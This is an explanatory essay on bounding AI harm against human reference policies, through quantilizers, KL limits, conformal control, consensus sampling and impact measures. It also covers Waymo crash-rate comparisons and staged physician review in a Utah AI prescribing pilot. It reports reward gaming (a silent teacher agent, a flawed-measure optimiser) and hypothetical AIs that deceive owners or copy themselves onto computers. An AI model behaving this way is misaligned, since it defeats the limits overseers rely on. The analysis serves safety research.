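Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that, when unsure, asks the person it imitates what to do. It keeps many models of how the person behaves and uses only those that have predicted best. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the person approves a refund 50 percent of the time and refuses 50 percent of the time, and another predicts 30 and 70 percent. The imitator approves 30 percent of the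 time, refuses 50 percent of the time and asks the person the remaining 20 percent of the time.

If the correct model is among those it takes seriously, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the person would. In a toy simulation, it recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations didn't suit them. Across 20 runs, it asked for help with an average of 487 requests, about 4 percent of the total, and no client quit.

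Cohen and colleagues also proved that an event that is unlikely enough when the person acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. This bound is far weaker than the quantilizer's. It loosens over time and tightens very slowly as the event becomes rarer. Even with two possible actions, 10 percent initial confidence in the correct model and a fairly lenient caution setting, the formula gives no useful bound for the first step unless the event is rarer than 1 in 10^300. The toy imitator did much better than the proof guarantees, but only the proof would cover a catastrophe nobody has seen.

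### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Developers of language models already use a kind of reference policy. They first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, then reward it for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ new(a) × ln(new(a) / base(a))

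Here new(a) and base(a) are the probabilities of action a under the new policy and the base model, and the result is in nats. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas a KL limit applies to the average logarithm of the ratio new(a)/base(a). The difference is large for rare harms. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its reference policy and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.01 percent. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 38 percent.

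*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a second problem, which would also affect a quantilizer. If people would never take some action, a limit set relative to the people themselves would rule it out, because any multiple of zero is zero. But a finite number of examples can't establish that people would never take the action, so a model trained on them may give it a chance of 1 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses this model as its reference could take the action 1 percent of the time.

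The problem is worst in new situations. An imitator trained on people's behaviour on ordinary days has no evidence against the theory that they behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do something simple and strange. It has to give that theory some weight, which a reward-seeking system can exploit. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can then be within a modest KL distance of the imitator, however careful the people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

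An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It used most of the budget on its first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably.

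A budget of 10 nats lets an agent do in every conversation what the base model does in one of 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's about 85 percent of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget, even though the distance per word was smaller. A developer should therefore limit the total distance rather than the distance per word.

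Silence is a mild failure, and the theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can build. But a small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also shows that a policy can do harm while staying close to the base policy. A policy allowed to depart only slightly from the base policy scored 0.87 on a flawed measure, while the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

Cohen and colleagues recommend using the imitator that asks for help as the reference, which they describe as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, an AI that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. In 2024 they knew of no practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

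### Calibrating on the trusted policy's records

A designer doesn't need a learned imitator if the trusted policy is a program whose probabilities are known, such as last year's version of an agent. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that program's records to decide how far a new version may depart from it. The designer chooses a target harm rate α. The method caps how much more likely each action can become, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and loosens the cap step by step until the estimated harm would exceed α.

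To estimate the harm, the method weights each old record by how often the new version would take that action relative to the old version. Suppose 10 of 999 records are harmful, and the new version would take those harmful actions three times as often. Each harmful record then counts three times, so the estimate is about 3 percent. The method then adds one imaginary harmful action with the largest weight that any action could have. If that weight is 5, the estimate rises to 3.5 percent, which is acceptable for a target of 5 percent but not for one of 3 percent.

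This uses information that a quantilizer lacks. If the records show that the new version's favoured actions are harmless, it can take them much more often without exceeding the target. But the imaginary harmful action limits the increase even when every record is harmless. With 999 harmless records and a target of 5 percent, no action can become more than about 53 times as likely, because a larger weight on the imaginary action would exceed the target by itself. With 10,000 harmless records, the multiple could be about 500, although a one-in-a-million success would still be rare.

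In a simulated task similar to designing proteins, more than 80 percent of an unrestricted system's proposals became unusable. Fairly loose limits, with α above 0.6, lowered that share and led to slightly better designs, because the system wasted fewer attempts. The only harm here was a failed proposal, so the experiment shows that control need not reduce usefulness, but not that the method can prevent disasters. Prinster and colleagues add that their guarantee holds on average, not for each decision, and that the designer may need to recalibrate if the system begins to face different situations.

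The average harm rate can also stay the same while the people harmed change. If the old version harms 5 people in 10,000 and the new version harms a different 5, the old version would have left those 5 unharmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a harm rate that compares a new policy's decisions with those of a reference policy, and suggests searching for policies that lower it.

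*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) similarly compares each person's outcome under treatment with their outcome under no treatment. In its example, a treatment improves the average outcome by helping 60 percent of people, but it harms the other 40 percent by the same amount. The paper's method limits the share of people harmed to α, so among m people the expected number harmed is at most mα. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method has to allow for the worst case that fits the data.

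### When no single policy is trustworthy

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) partly answer this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, for a developer who has several models and believes that some are safe, but doesn't know which. Their program picks a model at random and has it produce an answer. It usually accepts the answer if the other models were about as likely to give it, and usually rejects an answer that only one model was likely to give. After R rejections it gives no answer.

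The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models, where s is the number the developer believes are safe. R corresponds to 1/q, and lowering it tightens the limit on harm but makes the program decline more requests. If the program accepts 30 percent of answers, it declines 34 percent of requests when R is 3 and 3 percent when R is 10. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for this to work well, and that their bound applies to one request at a time, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many.

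### Long plans, many copies and careless people

A bound on each decision can become worthless over many decisions. Suppose an agent uses q = 0.5 separately at each of 20 steps. Each step at most doubles the probability of an action, but a particular sequence of actions can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. A disaster that people would cause by accident once in a million tries could become almost certain, even though every step looked fairly ordinary.

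The designer can avoid this by applying q once, to the whole plan. In a simple version, an imitator drafts 100 complete plans and the agent carries out the best one. No event can then become more than 100 times as likely, because it would have to occur in at least one of the 100 drafts. This makes the agent less useful, since it can't combine the best first step of one plan with the best second step of another. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences in simplified worlds and gives an efficient way to calculate what they should do, but it assumes that costs are independent.

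Running many copies of an agent can increase total harm, because harm grows with the number of decisions, as it did for the agent that deleted virtual machines. Suppose people make 1,000 decisions a day and cause a disaster once in a million decisions, or about once in three years. If copies of a 0.01-quantilizer make a million decisions a day, the bound allows 100 disasters a day. The owner could instead set q to limit the copies' total harm, just as the company with the shared server could allow all its agents together one lost file a year. This fails if the copies' actions are harmful only in combination. One person selling shares doesn't crash a market, so records of individual sellers don't show what a million simultaneous sales would do.

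The last objection is that some people in the reference may be careless. *When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. Careless people break this assumption, and a quantilizer can disproportionately select their work. Suppose 1 percent of engineers skip their safety checks and destroy data in 1 task out of 100, while the rest destroy data in 1 out of 100,000. The average is about 1 in 9,000. If the score rewards speed, the careless engineers' work ranks highest because they skip the checks. A 0.01-quantilizer then copies only them and destroys data in 1 task out of 100.

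If the designer removes the careless engineers from the reference, the same quantilizer destroys data in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. Supporters of the uniform standard make a similar choice when they exclude people in dangerous surroundings from the reference population. But removing the careless engineers requires a record of who skipped the checks, and a designer who knew to look for skipped checks could also have included the checks in the score.

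## Automated driving as a test case

Driving is one of the few kinds of work with good records of the harm people cause. US police file reports on crashes and public agencies estimate how many miles people drive, so a regulator can compare a driverless car's crash rate with a measured rate for human drivers. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has the best-documented fleet because it publishes detailed mileage and its competitors don't.

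### Making the rates comparable

The usual measure is crashes per million miles, counted separately by severity. Minor collisions are the most common but the least useful for this comparison, because driverless taxi companies have had to report scratches that most people would never mention to the police. A count of all collisions therefore makes the taxis look worse than they are. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page with data up to June 2026, focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

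Human crash rates also vary by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It therefore uses police records from the counties it serves, leaves out motorways, and weights each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. For example, if people had 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 3 in the suburbs, a fleet that drove two-thirds of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs would have a benchmark of 5. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

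People also fail to report many crashes to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects for this, which raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would appear to have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent.

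The last adjustment is to compare a driverless fleet with the human rate of crashed vehicles, not crashes, because the fleet's records cover only its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would therefore make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look 1.7 times as dangerous.

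*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how a comparison can mislead without such matching. It divides incidents from a public database by the autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to a national rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the database includes near misses, software faults and incidents outside California, so the paper rightly warns against reading much into the similarity.

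### The 2026 results

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, luck could explain part of the difference. A fleet that truly averaged nearly 9 such crashes over this distance could still have had only 3, but even 9 would be about 85 percent below the benchmark.

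Waymo chose these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They read companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police. Of that 22 percent, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

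That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two sources disagree much more about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it only raises 1.27 to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues use the whole built-up region while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's cars would have 64 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco,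 which is still a large improvement but smaller than the 90 percent Waymo reports. A regulator who set the limit at the human rate could make it more than three times as strict by measuring that rate across the whole region instead of mainly on the dense streets.

For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found only a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. Crashes with injuries make up over half of the recorded human-driver crashes in San Francisco but less than a third in Phoenix, as we would expect if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes.

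Some of Waymo's advantage may not come from better driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes its car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to adjust for this. The empty cars can't explain the whole advantage, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries, and an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the seat.

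The independent study's evidence on cyclists was inconclusive. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, and its true rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower than human drivers' to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger and more recent data are reassuring, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

These findings don't apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares the mix of crash types, which can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers.

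### Which driver sets the limit

Teoh and colleagues warn that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it crashes less than people do. The human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people drive on average rather than how well they can drive. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, instead complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

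Britain has chosen the stricter reference. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that hold driverless cars to a level "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The law already uses this benchmark for people, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The government published a draft in June 2026. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft has ten principles and the consultation's closing date is 9 September 2026.

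The UK government's draft safety principles for automated vehicles describe good driving instead of setting a crash rate. The ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five themes, including anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. An inspector can test for these before a car has driven millions of miles. But a car could pass every test and still crash in situations that nobody thought to test.

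The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully. Waymo compares its cars in simulations with a sober, attentive driver, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because the same person may be attentive on one street and distracted on the next.

A rough calculation illustrates the difference. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, puts the 2013 US road death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. It reports that alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. The table removes those shares from the death rate and applies the result to 3 trillion miles, roughly what Americans drive in a year.

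| Reference | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths permitted in 3 trillion miles |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1.09 | 33,000 |
| Without crashes involving alcohol | 0.64 | 19,000 |
| Also without distraction or fatigue | 0.51 | 15,000 |

The bottom row is probably too low for a driver who is merely sober, alert and rested, because some crashes involve more than one of these factors and removing drunk drivers should also remove the miles they drive. A sober driver can also die because someone else was drunk. But the table still includes people who speed. The careful driver's rate could easily be little more than half the average, and a limit based on it would then permit little more than half as many deaths.

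Injury claims depend less on the car than on the driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Those figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about a fifth fewer claims than drivers in general.

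The average driver is the right reference for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents, provided its taxis replace average driving, but a poor limit on acceptable risk. The average includes drunk driving, which we don't permit just because some people do it, and Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to establish what is safe enough. A limit matched to each city's average would have the same drawback as the relative standard in research ethics, since it would permit 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56, so it could meet a single limit in both.

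Waymo's injury rate is so far below the average driver's that it would pass even if careful drivers had half the average rate. The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more for fleets with weaker safety records, and for deaths, where evidence is limited.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock asked in 2016 how far a fleet must drive without killing anyone to show that it is no deadlier than people. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of none in n miles is:

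(1 − F)ⁿ

To have 95 percent confidence, the developer needs enough miles without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of matching the record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/F, the rule of thumb already applied to new drugs. With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

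One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Holding the fleet to the careful driver's rate of 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles requires about 590 million miles without a death, more than double the original distance. The required distance is shorter in a country with a higher death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 for 2022, at which about 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

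Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a higher figure than RAND's partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of having none.

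Showing that an automated fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths per mile, a developer would need 11 billion miles of driving for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. The same test for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. This is why there is strong evidence on Waymo's injury rate but not on its death rate.

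Even a clean record is evidence only about the cars that produced it. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the RAND argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo changes its software regularly and adds cities, so its 271.3 million miles combine many software versions. Counting only the current version would leave too few miles to learn much about rare crashes.

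Developers can supplement the record with simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a test based on crashes that people caused can't detect mistakes that only software would make.

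### Deploying before the cars are nearly perfect

If proving safety takes billions of miles of driving, regulators have to decide how long to wait. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late deployment in 500 possible futures. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

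Deploying the early cars saves more lives than waiting because they start preventing deaths 20 years sooner and improve with the miles they drive. RAND found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run. It acknowledged that the early cars "would still cause many crashes, injuries and fatalities", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had no influence on the work.

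By the formula in the first RAND study, a developer would need about 51 billion miles of driving to show that its cars were 10 percent less deadly than human drivers. A regulator therefore couldn't know that a fleet had met the 2017 study's threshold before allowing it on the roads. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car was safe enough.

Waymo's record also weakens the assumption that cars must go on general sale before they can become very safe. The company cut injury crashes by about four-fifths with a fleet that has driven, in total, less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. A regulator can therefore let a small fleet learn and expand it as the evidence improves. Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry.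 According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes led to the shutdown of Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes.

A harder objection is that even if driverless cars kill fewer people in total, some of the dead would have survived among human drivers. Supporters can't fully answer this by saying that nobody knows in advance who those people are and so everyone's risk falls, because some people's risk rises. A careful driver with a death rate of 0.51 would nearly double that risk by switching to a driverless car that is 10 percent safer than average, with a rate of 0.98. That driver can refuse to switch, but a cyclist can't opt out of meeting the cars, and may gain nothing from them if the cars are better at avoiding other cars than at avoiding bicycles. A regulator who accepts the RAND argument should therefore require separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, as well as a lower total.

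Total injuries could rise if driverless taxis lead to more driving. At 18 percent of the human injury rate, 100 Waymo miles carry the same risk as 18 human-driven miles, so injuries rise if fewer than 18 of those 100 miles replace human driving. Waymo is therefore wrong to say that injuries would rise only if the total miles people travel by car grew by over 80 percent.

### Why driving is easier to limit than other work

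The mile is a natural unit for measuring driving risk because a mile on the same street is much the same for a person and a machine. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had 9.4 harmful incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, using mileage figures that were partly guesses. General-purpose agents have no such unit. One task may be renaming a file and the next moving a company's entire database, so the rate of harm per task can fall simply because users give the agent easier work.

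Outsiders also notice crashes. A collision leaves damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim. US law also requires driverless car companies to report collisions. An AI agent's mistakes are easier to miss, and few companies have records of their own staff's mistakes for comparison.

A crash is never the purpose of a trip, just as a bruise is never the purpose of a blood study, so a regulator can push the crash rate towards zero without preventing trips. But an agent's user may want something deleted, so limiting deletions in the same way could make the agent less useful. Waymo can also choose where its cars drive, and it kept them off motorways during the years Teoh and colleagues studied. A general-purpose agent's tasks are chosen by its users, and some of those tasks have no record of human performance to compare with.

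Most crashes hurt only a few people, so an average over millions of miles is informative. An agent with access to a hospital's records could harm every patient with one command, and even an excellent average up to that day would not have shown the risk.

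## Letting an AI system do consequential work under a limit

A cure for a common disease would change the world more than most disasters do. Millions of people would live longer, pension funds would run short and hospitals would close wards. If every change counts against an AI system, it has a strong reason not to find the cure, even though people want it. Its designer needs a way to allow the cure and still prevent a chemical spill.

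### Safe, useful and free of human values

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be safe, useful and independent of human values at once. Suppose one plan would save a million people with a new medicine, and another would kill a million with a new germ. Because each plan decides whether a million people live or die, a measure that ignores what people value will give the two similar scores. If the designer sets the limit below those scores, the AI can't release the medicine, but if the limit is above them, the AI could release the germ. To forbid only the germ, the measure must reflect people's preference for staying alive.

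This is awkward because designers turned to impact measures to avoid writing down what people value. One possible reply comes from Turner's work on attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in what an agent could achieve. Turner has argued that AI catastrophes would mostly come from systems gaining power, so a designer can guard against them by penalising gains in the system's own abilities. An AI that gives doctors a recipe for a medicine can do little more than before, while one that takes control of the electricity grid can do much more. AUP can separate the two without knowing what people value. But it can't separate a recipe for a medicine from a recipe for a germ, because the AI may gain no power from giving somebody either one.

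Another option is to have the measure rank a plan's effects by size and have people approve or reject the large ones. The measure then doesn't need to include human values, because people apply their own when they judge each effect. This works only if the harm is among the large effects. In the chemical plant described earlier, 10 kilograms of poison would rank below 50 kilograms of oxygen, so a busy manager who read only the top of the list would miss the poison.

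Armstrong and Levinstein start from the benefit designers want, because designers usually know what that is but can't list every harm a powerful AI might do. Designers can then exempt that benefit from the limit, but it is hard to do so without also exempting harm that comes with it.

### Exempting the AI's message

Suppose an AI's only job is to write a recipe for a cancer drug. Compared with a world in which the AI stayed off, a working recipe would change a great deal, so a low-impact AI wouldn't write one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest leaving the content of the message out of the comparison. They add a machine that prints a random message if the AI fails to switch on. The measure then compares the world in which the AI wrote a message O with a world in which the machine happened to print the same message:

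impact = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

As before, V is one combination of values for the world's coarse features, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. If doctors read the recipe and save their patients, they do so whether the AI is on or off, so the cure adds nothing to the impact. If the AI also copies itself onto the hospital's computers, that happens only when the AI is on, so the penalty applies.

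But the limit exempts all effects of the message, including harmful ones. The drug might destroy patients' livers ten years later. The message might also persuade a reader to connect the AI to the laboratory's equipment. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this. Their method blocks the AI's other routes of influence, but the message can still be very dangerous.

This helps somewhat, because people can inspect a page of chemistry more easily than everything a powerful system might do. The designer can also limit what the message may contain. If the AI may only choose one of 20 known skin creams, it can't add an argument or invent a poison, though it can still choose the wrong cream and can't invent a better one.

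### Judging impact after an announced success

A designer can exempt the AI's result from the limit instead of its message. Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping the AI in a sealed box with a substitute that answers if the AI stays off, so that a sensible answer no longer reveals that the AI is on. The substitute might be a chatbot, a random selection of internet messages or a person. Without further changes, however, the AI would keep its impact low by imitating the substitute perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the substitute.

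The designer can get useful work from the AI by measuring its impact on the condition that somebody later announces a success. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 shares, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. After a year, the owner makes an announcement if the chosen share has outperformed the other 999. The measure compares the world where the AI was on with the world where it was off, given that the owner made the announcement in both. The owner gets rich in both worlds, so the profit isn't penalised. The random selector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, while a good enough AI might succeed nearly every time. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump", because it makes an outcome that could have happened anyway much more likely.

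The quantilizer, which draws from the most useful things people might do, relies on a similar idea. Both methods need success to have a reasonable chance without the AI. A 1 in 1,000 chance may be enough, as when an investor gets lucky. But suppose the random selector has a 1 in a trillion chance of producing a cure for cancer, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody announces one because of fraud or a mistake. An announcement made with the AI off would almost certainly be false, so the comparison world would still have cancer, and the measure would penalise the AI for a real cure. The method suits an AI that screens 1,000 existing compounds, one of which works, much better than an AI that has to invent a new one.

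The formula also covers only futures in which somebody announces a success. If the AI recommends a compound that injures the volunteers who test it, nobody makes the announcement, and the injuries don't count. The designer could fix this by adding a second comparison for futures without an announcement.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn against the simpler plan of telling the AI to bring about the announcement. The announcement is only loosely connected to what the owner wants, and the AI might get it by deceiving the owner. They consider the announcement a safe sign of success only in the comparison world, where no AI is trying to produce it.

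### The asteroid and the laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to divide a large task between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous change.

Suppose one AI, Alice, calculates the laser's x-coordinate and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. The designers build each to consider only what happens if the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate and still have a low impact. The same reasoning applies to Bob. In fact both are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

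Alice may be 99.9 percent sure that Bob is on, but its score depends only on what would happen if Bob were off. The penalty still discourages other behaviour, such as Alice copying itself onto other computers, because that would change the world even with Bob off.

The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe each other. A robot that must assume its partner is off, but sees it moving, has to find some complicated explanation. Armstrong and Levinstein say its behaviour would probably become undefined. So the method suits two programs that each output a number and receive no information about each other, but not two robots that have to carry the laser into position.

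Neither AI's measure counts the effects that the two coordinates have together. The designers want the measures to leave out the deflection, but the measures also leave out any harm the deflection causes. If a fragment of the asteroid destroyed a city, Alice's measure would not count the destruction, because the laser would have missed with Bob off. Somebody has to check the combined plan, just as somebody has to check the exempted message.

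People also have to know how to split the task into two harmless halves. This is easy for a laser that needs two numbers but much harder for a cure, since half of a drug's recipe may be useless or may describe a poison.

To let the AIs move around, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each one learn general rules about low impact while assuming that the other is off. Each AI would then build a second system that follows those rules in the real world. But an AI might learn a wrong rule, such as "Nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which counts as low impact in every case the AI considers. People can see that this rule is artificial, but it is hard to program an AI to recognize this.

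The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we can't tell from those emeralds alone which word will fit the ones first examined later.

### Asking which features may change

The computer scientists Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed in 2018 that an agent should ask people which features of the world it may change. Until somebody answers, the agent leaves alone every feature it isn't sure about. It works out which permissions could improve its plan and asks only about those.

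A hypothetical laboratory robot tests compounds for a new medicine. It could test more by taking over a colleague's microscope booking or using up a shared chemical, but it doesn't know whether either is allowed.

| What the robot may do | Compounds tested per week |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Take over the microscope booking | 70 |
| Use up the chemical | 75 |
| Both | 100 |

Suppose the robot can ask only one question. If it asks about the microscope and the answer is no, it will test 40 compounds a week when it might have been free to use the chemical and test 75, a loss of up to 35. If it asks about the chemical and the answer is no, it could lose up to 30, because it might have been free to use the microscope. It therefore asks about the chemical, because the worst possible loss is smaller. The robot never asks whether it may repaint the walls, since that wouldn't help it test anything.

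Asking gives the agent a little information about human values when it needs it, and lets the intended work go ahead without a general exemption. But a permission may cover more than the person meant. Someone who lets the robot use up the chemical expects it to use the chemical in experiments, not pour it down the sink. The agent also has to ask the right person, since a colleague may still object to losing the booking even if a manager allows it. And the agent can ask only about features in its own description of the world, so this method wouldn't help an agent that mistakes a home directory for a temporary folder.

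### Closer review for riskier actions

An ethics board lets a study exceed minimal risk if the researchers have stronger reasons and accept closer review, so it doesn't need a formula that exempts the study's benefits from the limit. A company could treat its AI agents' actions the same way. An agent might rename files without asking, delete backed-up files and report it afterwards, and delete other files only after an engineer approves.

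The agent can then take actions that exceed ordinary risk, but only with a person's approval. If deleting a folder carries no more expected harm than an engineer's routine work, the agent can go ahead on its own. If it carries more, a person has to judge whether the benefit is worth it. A cure for cancer would far exceed ordinary risk, and medicine already has a demanding process for approving it. A drug invented by an AI should go through the same laboratory tests and clinical trials as any other.

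Closer review requires time from people who understand what they are approving, so a company that wants an agent to work quickly has to decide when to lighten the review. A pilot in Utah shows one way to make that decision.

### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health begin writing initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

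Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan for reviewing the results:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
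| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Not stated | A physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

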